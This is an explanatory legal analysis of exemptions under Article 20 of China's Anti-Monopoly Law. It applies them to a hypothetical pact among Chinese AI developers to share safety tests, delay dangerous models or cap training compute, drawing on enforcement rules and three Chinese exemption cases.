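# Exemptions for agreements between competitors under Article 20 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, and how an AI safety pact would fare

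## How Chinese law prohibits and exempts agreements between competitors

The Anti-Monopoly Law (AML), China's competition statute, took effect on 1 August 2008, and its first amendment took effect on 1 August 2022. One chapter prohibits agreements in which companies restrict competition among themselves. Article 20 can exempt such an agreement if the companies prove that it fits one of seven grounds. For five of the seven, they must also prove that the agreement does not severely restrict competition and that consumers share in the benefits.

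The exemption matters for AI safety because some joint safety measures by rival developers would look like a cartel to a competition lawyer. For example, several Chinese developers might agree not to train models above a certain capability until those models pass a shared set of tests. Each company would give up a way of getting ahead of the others, and customers would wait longer for better products. The AML's ban on agreements between competitors contains no general exception for good motives, and it expressly covers agreements to restrict the development of new technology. If the ban applies to such a pact, Article 20 is the main basis for permitting it.

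American developers already face a version of this problem under US law. In September 2026 four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, and did so largely in public and on one day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leading figures at the other three companies agreed. Amodei wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The allegations are unproven, and the court will decide the case under a different statute from China's. Chinese developers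 in the same position could at least argue from a written exemption clause.

### From definition to exemption

Articles 16 to 21 make up the AML's chapter on monopoly agreements. Article 16 defines a monopoly agreement as "any agreement, decision or other concerted practice which eliminates or restricts competition" (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2022, English translation). The term is a little misleading, since the parties don't need to hold a monopoly, and the definition sets no minimum size or market share.

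A monopoly agreement can be oral, according to a joint compliance manual for businesses from the Guangdong Administration for Market Regulation and Hong Kong Competition Commission. The manual explains that it can also be a "decision", typically a charter or resolution by which a trade association binds its members, or a concerted practice, in which companies coordinate by signalling their intentions or exchanging information without an agreement. The main implementing rules are the Provisions on Prohibiting Monopoly Agreements ("the Provisions"), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the national competition regulator. Under the current text, 市场监管总局's *禁止垄断协议规定* (2023), the factors for finding a concerted practice similarly include whether the companies behaved uniformly and whether they communicated. Matching public pledges could therefore still be prohibited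 even if the companies never made a contract.

The companies can also use the definition as their first defence, because cooperation that does not restrict competition is not a monopoly agreement and needs no exemption. Developers could make that argument with some confidence if they publish their safety research for anyone to use, but not if they agree to delay their products.

Which prohibition comes next depends on who made the agreement:

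- Article 17 covers horizontal agreements, meaning those between competitors. It names five types (price fixing, output limits, market division, limits on new technology or products, and joint boycotts) and ends with a catch-all for other agreements that SAMR finds to be monopoly agreements.
- Article 18 covers vertical agreements, meaning those between a company and its supplier or customer. Its named types are fixed resale prices and minimum resale prices, again with a catch-all.
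- Article 19 prohibits a company from organising other companies' monopoly agreements or giving them substantive help.

Competitors have fewer ways to defend an agreement than suppliers and customers do. Article 18 allows the parties to a resale-price agreement to avoid the prohibition by proving that it has no anticompetitive effect, and it also has a safe harbour for companies with small market shares. Article 17 has neither provision, so rival developers whose agreement falls under it must rely on Article 20 for an exemption.

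The 2022 amendment introduced the ban on organising and assisting, which could matter to people who don't think of themselves as cartel members. The Guangdong and Hong Kong authorities give two examples: an outsider who plays a decisive part in setting an agreement's scope or main content, and a company that deals separately with several competitors and becomes the channel through which they coordinate. A testing firm that drafts a safety pact and passes each developer's plans to the others might fit either description. Article 21 separately bars trade associations from organising their members to do anything the chapter prohibits.

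If an agreement is exempt under Article 20, then Article 17, Article 19 and the first paragraph of Article 18 do not apply, so the exemption protects the agreement's organiser as well as its parties. Article 20 does not mention Article 21, but an association that organises an exempt agreement has presumably not organised anything "prohibited". Article 20 does not exempt agreements from Article 22, the separate ban on abuse of a dominant market position.

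### The seven grounds

The official Chinese text appears in the national legislature's gazette, alongside the decision that amended the law: 全国人大常委会's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国反垄断法》的决定* (2022). In plain words, Article 20 exempts agreements that companies make:

1. to improve technology, or to research and develop new products;
2. to raise product quality, cut costs or increase efficiency, by unifying product specifications or standards or by having each company specialise;
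3. to make small and medium-sized businesses more efficient and more competitive;
4. to achieve social public interests such as saving energy, protecting the environment or providing disaster relief;
5. to relieve a serious fall in sales or obvious overproduction in an economic downturn;
6. to protect legitimate interests in foreign trade and foreign economic cooperation;
7. in other circumstances laid down by law or by the State Council, China's cabinet.

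Article 20's list of exemptions includes neither AI nor safety in general. The legislature wrote these grounds in 2007 and did not change their wording in 2022, so a safety pact has to fit under a ground written for other purposes. Joint research on safety techniques fits best under technological improvement, and common tests under unified standards. The obvious ground for a limit on dangerous capabilities is the social public interest. The Chinese text of that ground includes an open-ended "such as" (等), which allows for interests beyond the three it names.

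The exact wording of the second ground is easy to lose in translation. In the Chinese sentence, better quality, lower cost or greater efficiency is the purpose, and a common standard is the means. The Guangdong and Hong Kong manual lists standardisation in English as if it were a purpose in its own right. On the official text, developers who adopt a common safety standard would have to connect it to quality, cost or efficiency. (The manual itself gives way to the law wherever the two differ.)

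SAMR can extend the prohibition, because the catch-all in Article 17 covers any other monopoly agreements it identifies, but under the last ground in Article 20 only a law or the State Council can add to the exemptions. A sympathetic regulator could interpret the existing grounds broadly, but on this wording it could not create a new one for AI safety.

Under Article 20's second paragraph, companies relying on grounds 1 to 5 must also prove that their agreement will not severely restrict competition in the relevant market and that it will let consumers share the resulting benefits. Any agreement that needs an exemption restricts competition to some extent, since otherwise it would not meet the definition in Article 16. The first condition is therefore a matter of degree, and the AML contains no figure or test for what counts as severe. The English translation of the Standing Committee's text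 has "substantially" instead of "severely", while the Guangdong and Hong Kong authorities use "seriously", which is closer to the Chinese (严重).

Neither condition applies to grounds 6 and 7. On the wording alone, an agreement that protects legitimate foreign-trade interests could qualify even if it severely restricted competition and did not benefit consumers. The Guangdong and Hong Kong manual describes exemption more strictly, as requiring proof that an agreement's other advantages outweigh its harm to competition. Article 20 contains no such general balancing test, so it is unclear how much weight the manual's description would carry for these two grounds.

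Both paragraphs of Article 20 place the burden of proof on the companies. If the evidence on a ground or a condition is inconclusive, the exemption fails. This is a problem for a safety pact because its main benefit would be preventing accidents, and it is hard to prove that an accident would have happened without the pact.

The law's stated aims can also conflict. Article 1 lists fair competition, economic efficiency, consumers' interests and the social public interest, and the 2022 amendment added the encouragement of innovation. Wang (2023), in *Highlights and Issues Concerning the Amendment of China's Antimonopoly Law*, objected to the addition because it leaves open which aim should prevail when protecting competition conflicts with encouraging innovation. A pact to slow AI development would raise a different conflict, because competition and innovation would both weigh against it while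 the social public interest would weigh in its favor.

### Old and new article numbers

Court judgments, penalty decisions and commentary from before August 2022 call the exemption clause Article 15. The 2022 amendment renumbered it as Article 20 and changed only its cross-references to other articles, so older discussions of the seven grounds still apply. The current Article 15 defines "undertaking" (the law's word for a business) and "relevant market". Dentons' *Contrast Table Of Anti-Monopoly Law Of The People's Republic Of China* (2022) shows the two versions of the chapter side by side, and the amending decision gives the article numbers for the provisions on fines and civil liability.

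| Subject | Before August 2022 | Since August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a monopoly agreement | Article 13, second paragraph | Article 16 |
| Agreements between competitors | Article 13, first paragraph | Article 17 |
| Agreements with suppliers or customers | Article 14 | Article 18 |
| Organising or assisting | none | Article 19 |
| Exemption | Article 15 | Article 20 |
| Trade associations | Article 16 | Article 21 |
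| Fines for monopoly agreements | Article 46 | Article 56 |
| Civil liability | Article 50 | Article 60 |

The Provisions are numbered separately and have their own amendment history. SAMR amended them in December 2025, effective 1 February 2026, mainly to set the safe harbour thresholds for vertical agreements, as CMS's *SAMR Issues Amended Provisions Defining Safe Harbour Thresholds* explains.

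### Who applies the law

SAMR enforces the AML and authorises its provincial counterparts to handle cases within their own territory. Under the 2023 text of the Provisions, SAMR itself handles agreements that cross provincial lines, complex cases, cases with major national impact, and any others it thinks it should handle directly, though it can assign such cases to a province. A pact among China's leading AI developers would almost certainly fall to SAMR. Signing the pact abroad would change little, since Article 2 extends the law to conduct outside China that restricts competition in the Chinese market.

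Companies can claim an exemption during SAMR's investigation. Article 51 gives them a right to put their case, and SAMR must check the facts, reasons and evidence they offer. If SAMR rejects the claim and finds a violation, it orders the companies to stop, confiscates their unlawful gains and fines each of them between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales. A company with no sales that year, which could include a young AI laboratory, faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan. If the companies have not yet carried out the agreement, the maximum fine is 3 million yuan. Executives and others personally responsible for the agreement risk fines of up to 1 million yuan each. In exceptionally serious cases, SAMR can multiply the fine by two to five.

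The same questions can reach the courts in two ways. A company that disagrees with SAMR's decision can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue the regulator. Anyone who suffers a loss from a monopoly agreement can bring a civil claim under Article 60, and the Guangdong and Hong Kong authorities confirm that mainland claimants can do so without a prior decision by the regulator. Since 2022, public prosecutors at city level and above have also been able to sue where a monopoly agreement harms the social public interest. A rival developer or a customer could therefore sue over a safety pact even if SAMR chose not to act against it.

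When the legislature amended the law, participants disagreed about how far courts may go beyond the five named types. Some wanted the statute to confirm that courts can identify unlisted monopoly agreements. Others doubted that courts should, because such cases involve so much economic policy. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, whose report is in the same issue of the gazette, thought that a court deciding a monopoly case must also make the final judgment on unlisted conduct. But it found too little practical experience and too much disagreement to write a detailed rule, so it settled for a general clause on coordination between regulators and courts.

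China enforces its competition law mainly through the regulator, whereas litigation plays a larger role in Europe and the United States, according to an article summarised in 环球网's *反垄断措施密集出台,《金融时报》发文称正重塑中国竞争逻辑* (2026). SAMR brings few cases for an economy of China's size. In 2025 it opened 20 market monopoly cases and imposed 653 million yuan in fines and confiscations, according to the summary of its annual report in 人民日报海外版's *反垄断执法“成绩单”出炉* (2026). MLex's *China's SAMR publishes 2025 antitrust enforcement report* (2026) converts the sum to $96.4 million and reports 22 concluded cases. SAMR also completed 706 merger reviews that year.

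The *People's Daily* picks out agreements in industries unrelated to AI, one among driving schools in two districts of Chongqing and another among 31 vehicle-testing firms in the city of Daqing, organised by their trade association. Early in 2026 the regulator also acted against an industry alliance in polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels. With twenty cases a year, an ordinary agreement between competitors may run little risk of an investigation, but a public pact among the country's best-known AI companies would be easier for the regulator to find.

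The rules may change again. SAMR announced on 2 December 2026 that it would further improve the AML and its supporting rules during the 2026–2030 five-year plan, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua (张 and 赵, 2026, in *国家市场监督管理总局*).

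## Which terms of an AI safety pact the prohibition reaches

Developers need an exemption only for an agreement that the law would otherwise prohibit. Most promises China's AI companies have made so far are too limited to require one, because each company still tests its own models and decides when to release them. A pact that could slow a dangerous race would have to go further, and some of its terms would match conduct listed in Article 17.

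### What Chinese developers have signed

The broadest promises are in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not among them.

Each signatory promises to put someone in charge of safety, manage risks throughout a model's life, and have specialists attack each model in search of flaws ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating it. It also promises to secure its data and infrastructure, tell the public what a model can do and where it may fail, and research the dangers of newer systems such as agents. Each company defines its own risk baseline, with no shared threshold of danger, and nobody has the power under the text to punish a company that breaks its commitments.

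Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the commitments still matter because the Alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Recommendations and a pledge from the Alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry is still close to the Alliance, and one of its deputy directors-general attended the Alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026 (SESEC, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, 2026). A company that ignores the commitments breaks no law, but regulations may later include them.

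A longer version appeared in July 2025 under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions. It adds a commitment to international cooperation, including sharing experience of identifying and controlling risks, and has more on misuse in high-risk settings. Accounts differ on whether companies were supposed to sign it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other important companies were missing. A reader commented under the article that the new text was only a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the original commitments.

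Three Chinese companies have also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was among the 16 original signatories, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined the following February. These commitments are stricter. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that signatories must set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they will stay below them. In extreme cases, they must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Singer suggests the Chinese text has no such red lines because the government wants AI to help the economy and does not want to appear to overregulate. As of October 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

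Two agreements from 2026 concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In early February, 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by the Alliance, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In July, the China Internet Association released a "self-regulatory pact" on how agents collect and use personal data. Its first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

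The AML can apply to these promises even though they are voluntary, because a concerted practice needs no binding agreement. The content of the existing commitments keeps them outside the prohibition. Even the Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds, so they have not agreed with each other on which models to withhold or when.

### A pact with six terms

The table lists six terms that a stronger agreement between China's leading developers might contain, each with the closest existing promise. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help.

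| Term | What the signatories would agree | Closest existing promise |
|---|---|---|
| A | To run common safety tests and publish the results | Each company red-teams its own models |
| B | To share information on hazards and misuse | A general aim of sharing experience, in the July 2025 text |
| C | To do safety research jointly | Each company does its own research and shares the findings |
| D | To release no model, or its weights, above a danger threshold until its developer has shown that safeguards work | The Seoul commitments, with thresholds that each company sets |
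| E | To cap the computing power used in training, or pause training | The Seoul promise not to develop a model in extreme cases |
| F | To have no dealings with developers who do not sign | None |

Article 17 applies only if the signatories compete with each other. The Supreme People's Court's 2024 Interpretation, which has governed civil monopoly cases since 1 July 2024, defines competitors as independent companies at the same stage of business whose products are close substitutes. Companies that might enter the same market count too. A cybersecurity firm or telecom operator that signed the pact could therefore count as DeepSeek's competitor if it was likely to start selling similar models.

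Companies under common control count as one business and cannot form a cartel with each other. This exception probably wouldn't help an AI safety pact much. Alibaba and Tencent both back MiniMax, for example, but a stake matters only if it brings control or decisive influence.

### Terms D, E and F: conduct that Article 17 names

The 2023 text of the Provisions gives examples of each of the five listed types. The December 2025 amendment probably kept the examples for competitors, though their article numbers may have changed.

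E is the easiest term to classify. One of the examples under the heading of new technology is an agreement to restrict investment in, or research and development of, new technologies, processes or products. A joint pause on training fits that description almost word for word. A compute cap fits it too, because the example covers agreements that "restrict" (限制) research, and a cap can do that without stopping it. A cap may also match a separate example, about restricting the purchase, lease or use of new equipment, because developers train their models on chips that they buy or rent. The signatories would still be free to compete through better algorithms and data, which might matter when they argue about how severe the restriction is.

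The rules on output fit E less well. They cover agreements to limit or stop production, including production of a particular variety or model of a product. Training is closer to designing a product than to producing units of it. If the pact also limited the computing power each company could use to serve customers, that would look much more like an ordinary output limit.

D restricts only what happens after research, so the developers could argue that it does not limit the *development* of new technology. That argument is reasonable but unlikely to be enough, because the same list includes refusing to use new technologies or products and ends with restriction "by other means". A developer also has less reason to build a model if it knows it can't sell it until its rivals' threshold is met.

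The prohibition could also reach D through the output rules, which cover limits on the quantity that companies put on the market, including limits on particular models of a product. D sets that quantity at zero for some AI models until their developers satisfy the test. The rules fit less well when a company would have given the weights away, since it would have made no sales. A release queue, in which the signatories took turns launching their models, might also divide the market, because the Provisions include dividing up the times at which companies sell, and extend the rules on market division to technology and services.

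The label SAMR chooses affects whether developers can have an investigation suspended. A company under investigation can ask SAMR to suspend the case in return for a promise to remove the effects of its conduct. SAMR must refuse if the suspected agreement is about prices, output or market division, but the Provisions do not extend that bar to limits on new technology or to boycotts. Developers could therefore offer to rewrite D if SAMR treated it as a limit on new technology and had not already concluded that it was a monopoly agreement, but not if SAMR treated it as an output limit.

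The prohibition does not apply to a developer that holds back a model on its own initiative. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model, and curbs on cyber offence in Kimi. If each company made those decisions alone, there was no agreement for Article 17 to prohibit, even if the result looked much like D.

F is a joint boycott, which under the Provisions includes jointly refusing to supply, sell to or buy from particular companies. Several signatories of the Alliance's commitments sell cloud computing as well as AI models, so a smaller developer that stayed outside the pact could lose access to the computers it trains on.

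A Beijing case suggests that the signatories could not defend F by arguing that it targets nobody in particular because any developer can escape it by signing. Cheng (2017), in *The Meaning of Restriction of Competition Under the Monopolistic Agreements Provisions*, describes a seafood wholesalers' association whose members fixed prices and agreed not to sell whole scallops to competing non-members. The court held that the refusal was a monopoly agreement, reasoning in part that non-members who could still buy whole scallops would have less incentive to join the association and accept its prices. F is also meant to pressure competitors to join. The comparison is imperfect, because the scallop boycott supported a price cartel and F would support a safety rule, but that difference is relevant to whether F qualifies for an exemption, not to whether the prohibition covers it.

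Official encouragement would not take D, E or F outside the prohibition. Under the Provisions, companies are still liable if they made a monopoly agreement because a government body abused its powers, although SAMR may reduce the penalty if they prove that the body forced them into it. Cheng also describes concrete producers in Nanjing who pointed out that their agreed price was below one recommended by the city's housing commission. The court upheld the fine without addressing that point. A ministry's praise for a safety pact would presumably not help either, unless a law or the State Council brought the pact within Article 20's last ground.

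### Whether anyone must prove harm

Terms D, E and F match listed types, but lawyers have disagreed about whether a match is enough for the prohibition to apply. Article 17 prohibits the listed types as "monopoly agreements", which by definition restrict competition. On one reading, the legislature has already decided that the listed types do so. On the other, restricting competition is a separate requirement, so a price-fixing agreement among companies too small to affect the market would not be a monopoly agreement.

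Under the second reading, the signatories could argue that the pact needs no exemption under Article 20 because D delays a handful of models by a few weeks and leaves competition as strong as before.

The courts have mostly preferred the first reading. Cheng found eight court cases under the AML about agreements between competitors, six of which involved trade associations. Most of the courts condemned the agreement without examining its effects in detail. In the earliest case, two makers of construction materials had agreed to fix prices, share out markets and rig bids, and one sued the other for breaking the deal. The court in Nantong accepted that the market-sharing term did not restrict competition from other firms, but found it enough that the two companies had stopped competing with each other. It struck the agreement down, so the company that had complied could not enforce it. A signatory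 that sued a rival for breaching D would run the same risk.

The best-known exception is the Shenzhen pest control case, which concerned a "self-discipline pact". Members of a trade association agreed to treat any tender below 80% of an official recommended price from 1997 as unfair competition, and offenders could be barred from providing the service. A customer sued, saying it had overpaid. The Shenzhen court put the members' market share at 32% and thought the effect on competition was limited. It expected the customer to show fewer pest controllers, higher prices or worse service. The Guangdong High People's Court upheld the decision in 2012. It put the market share even lower, at 22.31%, and agreed that a restriction of competition needed proof even in a price-fixing case.

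Cheng regards this as an anomaly, along with a 2015 judgment that upheld price fixing by travel agencies because it prevented "vicious competition". Regulators at the time were stricter than those courts. In their decisions, they listed the harm that cartels generally do but gave no evidence that it had happened in the particular case. Cheng considers this equivalent to treating cartels as illegal in themselves.

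His survey offers only limited guidance on an AI pact. It covers cases up to 2017, and every agreement in it was a familiar kind of cartel. None of the court cases he describes concerned a limit on new technology. A judge who would condemn price fixing without further inquiry might want to know more about an agreement to delay a dangerous model, because judges have much less experience with how such agreements affect a market.

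The Supreme People's Court has changed its position on the question. Its 2012 rules for civil cases presumed that an agreement of a listed type restricted competition unless the defendants proved otherwise. Cheng thought that the pest controllers might have won even under that rule, by pointing to their small market share and the competitors outside their association.

The 2024 Interpretation repealed the 2012 rules and did not repeat their general rebuttal rule for competitors. It puts the burden of disproving harm on defendants in resale-price cases, which are vertical, and lists factors that courts may weigh when judging the effects of vertical agreements. It has no equivalent provisions for the listed horizontal types. A claimant who alleges one of those types need not provide evidence to define the relevant market, which suggests that the claimant need not prove effects in that market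 either.

The most natural conclusion is that a claimant no longer has to prove that a listed type of agreement restricts competition, and that the defendants' main way to escape the prohibition is Article 20. The Provisions support this conclusion, because they prohibit the listed types outright and require evidence of a restriction only for other agreements between competitors.

But the Court has not expressly said that defendants may never dispute the effects of a listed type of agreement, and they can still argue from the definition in Article 16. The Court also does not treat every justification as a matter for Article 20. The 2024 Interpretation has a rule, specific to medicines, for cases where a drug patent holder pays a generic manufacturer to stay out of the market. The defendant can show that the payment only covers the cost of settling the companies' patent dispute, or has another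 legitimate reason.

An AI pact might gain little even if the courts returned to the pest control approach. The pest controllers succeeded because most of the market was outside their agreement. A pact to withhold dangerous models works only if nearly everyone capable of building them takes part, so its members would hold most of the market. A pact that left out enough rivals to have little effect on competition would leave those rivals free to release the models.

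### Terms A and C: the catch-all

Common tests and joint research match none of the five listed types, so Article 17 can reach them only through its catch-all. The Provisions then require evidence that the agreement eliminates or restricts competition, and reserve the decision for SAMR itself, which means that a provincial regulator cannot make it. SAMR must consider:

- what the companies agreed and whether they carried it out
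- how competitive the market is, and the companies' share and control of it
- the effect on prices, quantities and quality
- the effect on market entry and technological progress
- the effect on consumers and other companies

A claimant in court must also show more than in a case about a listed type of agreement. Under the 2024 Interpretation, it must generally define the relevant market, unless it has direct proof that the companies have significant market power or that the agreement restricts competition.

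On these factors, A looks fairly safe in its basic form. Published results let customers compare models, which should make developers compete harder on safety. But if the largest companies chose tests that only they could afford to run, smaller developers would find it harder to enter the market. An association that issued such tests as a standard would face a separate problem, because the Provisions prohibit trade associations from publishing standards whose content restricts competition.

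The consequences of failing the test also matter. If a company can still release a model that fails but must publish its score, the signatories have agreed only to inform people, whereas a promise not to release the model is an agreement to D.

C is similar. Several developers could study how to detect deception in AI models, publish the results and still compete in everything else. Sharing a cost that none of them wanted to bear alone could even improve competition. But joint research agreements often include side conditions. A promise not to pursue the same research independently, or not to use a rival method, would restrict the development or use of new technology, which Article 17 names. An agreement with such a promise would need an exemption, though the joint research alone probably would not.

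Depending on how the pact is drafted, a challenge to another term could also put A and C at risk. When part of an agreement is void for breaching the AML, the 2024 Interpretation allows courts to strike out other terms that are closely connected to it and have no independent purpose, or that make the prohibited conduct easier. If the tests serve only to decide which models D would block, a court might strike them out along with D. Developers who want to keep the tests even if D is void would do better to put them in a separate agreement and give them a use that doesn't depend on D.

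### Term B: when shared information becomes a concerted practice

B is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the companies share and what they do next. A warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards lets every developer fix the weakness without revealing much about a rival's business. If the warning also includes the rival's launch date, training budget or next model's abilities, the other developers learn how hard they need to compete.

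The Provisions prohibit competitors from reaching a listed type of agreement through methods that include exchanging "sensitive information". The 2023 text does not define the term. Prices and customer lists would be obvious candidates in most industries, and in AI, release schedules and computing plans probably deserve the same caution. The rule covers exchanges through data, algorithms and other technology, so it applies to a shared incident database as well as to a meeting.

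A concerted practice requires coordinated behaviour, so exchanging information does not prove one by itself. But under the 2024 Interpretation, a claimant can start with preliminary evidence that the companies behaved alike and either communicated or operated in a market whose structure favours coordination. If this evidence makes coordination fairly likely, the companies must give a reasonable explanation. If they can't, the court may find a concerted practice.

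Suppose one developer tells three others that its unreleased model can help a novice make a biological weapon and that it will postpone the launch by six months. Within two weeks, the other three postpone their launches too. Nobody signed term D, but a claimant can now show that the companies communicated under term B and then behaved alike. Because that behaviour restricts new products, it falls within one of the listed types of prohibited agreement.

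Their best defence would be that each reacted independently to the same danger. The Court's definition of a reasonable explanation includes independent responses to changes in the market and in competition, "etc.", which leaves room for a newly discovered hazard. The defence would be credible if each company had tested its own model, found a similar problem and recorded its reasons before it knew what the others would do. It would be much weaker if they had all learned of the six-month delay first. The first developer did not need to disclose its launch plans to describe the hazard, so the simplest precaution is to leave them out.

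Sharing information on misuse carries a different risk. If one developer tells the others that a business customer is using its model for fraud, and they all close that customer's account, the result resembles a joint refusal to sell. Each developer can reduce this risk by checking the evidence and making its own decision. A shared blacklist that every signatory had to follow would be a boycott agreement, even though most people would support its purpose.

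An intermediary could help by removing company names and commercial details from warnings before passing them on. But if it also passed on the companies' plans, it could breach the ban on assisting monopoly agreements. Under the 2024 Interpretation, it could then be jointly liable for a claimant's losses unless it proved that it neither knew nor should have known about the agreement.

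## How courts and regulators have treated exemption claims

Companies asked for an exemption in three published cases, two decided by courts and one by a regulator. They lost all three because they could not prove their claims. The cases concern driving lessons, vehicle inspections and English courses, so they are a better guide to the evidence an AI safety pact would need than to how a judge would view AI safety.

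### The Zhejiang driving schools

In the leading case, fifteen driving schools in Luqiao, a district of Taizhou in Zhejiang province, signed a joint-operation agreement and a "self-discipline" pact. China Trade News (2022) reports that they wanted to prevent "vicious competition", which usually means a price war. They funded a new joint company to run driver training across the whole district, collect the fees and share out the proceeds.

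About six months after the company started, two of the schools, Jili and Chengrong, pulled out. They sued the other 13 in the Ningbo Intermediate People's Court and asked it to declare both documents void as horizontal monopoly agreements. The case therefore reached court without a regulator or learner driver having to discover the arrangement.

The Ningbo court found that the disputed terms fixed prices, limited output and divided the market, and held them void. However, it seems to have exempted the schools' common fee, on the reasoning that, judging by general experience, a joint company offering uniform services would lower costs, improve quality and increase efficiency. The newspaper's summary does not make clear which court reasoned this way, but it was almost certainly the Ningbo court. According to MLex's *Driving schools' arguments for competition-law exemptions are rejected by China's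 Supreme Court* (2022), the lower court had partly supported the exemption claim, and the Supreme People's Court overturned its conclusion.

This reasoning follows the aims of Article 20's second ground (then in Article 15), which covers only common standards and specialisation. Uniform services might pass as a common standard, but a uniform price is harder to fit because schools can teach the same course and still charge different fees.

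The 13 schools and their joint company appealed. On 22 December 2021, the Supreme People's Court rejected the exemption because the schools had not proved that they met the law's three criteria. These are presumably that a statutory ground for exemption applies, that the agreement does not severely restrict competition, and that consumers share the benefit. The Court also declared both documents void in full, whereas the Ningbo court had struck out only the disputed terms.

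The Court held that a contract term that breaches competition law's prohibitions is in principle void, because that law protects the efficiency of the whole economy and the social public interest. The phrase "social public interest" also appears in Article 20's fourth ground for exemption. Developers who argued that their safety pact served the public interest would therefore be addressing a court that already considers protecting competition to be in the public interest.

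The two courts differed over how much a judge may assume. The Ningbo court's assumption was plausible, since one enrolment office for 15 schools probably costs less than 15 offices. But learners would benefit only if the schools passed on the savings, and schools that no longer competed on price had little reason to. The schools could have tried to show that learners benefited by comparing the cost of enrolling each learner, fees and pass rates before and after the joint company opened. The signatories of a safety pact that has not yet begun would have no such figures and would have to rely on forecasts or on experience elsewhere.

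The ruling appeared in the digest of 2021 decisions from the intellectual property tribunal of the Supreme People's Court. In November 2022, the Court also included it among ten typical antitrust cases, which are published to guide lower courts. The 2024 Interpretation lists four facts that defendants must prove when they claim an exemption in a civil case.

### The Guizhou vehicle-inspection stations

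The second, more recent court case shows how a claim can fail on a single condition. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) published it on 10 September 2026 as one of that year's six typical antitrust cases, with the companies' names removed.

In February 2023 four companies that inspected vehicles in the same county signed an agreement to "integrate" their businesses. Companies A and B would keep inspecting vehicles and pay C and D a share of the profits to close. All four would set inspection fees together, and nobody could sell C's surplus equipment within the county. To carry out the plan, A and B posted their business figures in a WeChat group each month, along with a table showing what each company was owed.

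According to the tables, A and B owed D more than 160,000 yuan for June 2024 to March 2025, but they refused to pay, saying the partnership had made a loss. D sued for breach of contract in the Tongzi County court in Guizhou province. The court noticed that the contract looked like an agreement between competitors to restrict competition. It had no power to hear monopoly cases, so it transferred the dispute to the Guiyang Intermediate People's Court.

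The Guiyang court held that closing two stations, keeping the equipment out of the county and setting fees jointly made the contract a horizontal monopoly agreement under Article 17. All the parties, including D, then claimed an exemption. The company suing for its share of the profits had as much reason as its opponents to defend the contract, because its claim depended on the contract being valid.

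The exemption failed because the companies offered no evidence that consumers would share in the agreement's benefits. The Court's summary does not identify the ground they relied on, but the judges must have treated it as one of the first five, since the consumer condition does not apply to the other two.

Closing half the stations may well have saved money, because two busy stations need fewer staff and less equipment than four quiet ones. A lawyer could have presented that as greater efficiency. The judges did not have to decide whether the saving was real, because even a proven saving would not have been enough without evidence that drivers paid less or got better service. The contract gave the owners joint control of the fees and paid two of them to stay closed.

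The court also declared the whole contract void because its core was price fixing and the exclusion of competition, and no other part had an independent purpose. D therefore received nothing. The judges saw its claim as a request for help dividing the profits of a monopoly. Nobody appealed, and the court sent the evidence to the local market regulator, which may fine all four companies as a result.

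The Supreme People's Court concluded from the case that cooperation between small and medium-sized businesses can also be a monopoly agreement if they set prices together or cut output. Its selection of the case signals approval but does not bind other courts. In 人民法院报's *2026年人民法院反垄断典型案例”专家点评* (2026), the competition scholar Han Wei of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences praised the county court for looking behind the form of the contract. Han wrote that cartels often hide inside ordinary business cooperation, and that judges can easily miss them if they treat the dispute as a normal contract case. Han focused mainly on how the case moved between courts and on to the regulator, and did not discuss the exemption.

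Both court cases began with a dispute between the companies, and an AI safety pact could lead to one too. A developer that regretted joining might sue to have the pact declared void, as the two driving schools did. A developer that had paused its work in return for compensation might sue for the money, as company D did. An arbitration clause would not guarantee that the dispute stayed private, because under the 2024 Interpretation a signatory could still bring a monopoly lawsuit.

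### Exemption claims before the regulators

The third ruling concerns a vertical agreement. In July 2022 Beijing's market regulator fined a company that held the licence for an English-teaching brand and worked with franchised schools. From 2014 to 2021 the company fixed the prices of the schools' courses through contracts, internal rules and regional price lists. It also gave customer-service staff standard answers about prices. The fine was about 942,000 yuan, or 3% of the company's 2020 sales. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤) describes the decision in its review of the year, *反垄断领域 2022 年度盘点（下）* (2022).

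The company argued that price control in a franchise fell under the last ground for exemption, which covers other circumstances specified by law or the State Council. The regulator replied that the company had not proved that fixed prices were necessary to keep the business model uniform and the brand consistent, or that the agreement did no harm to competition.

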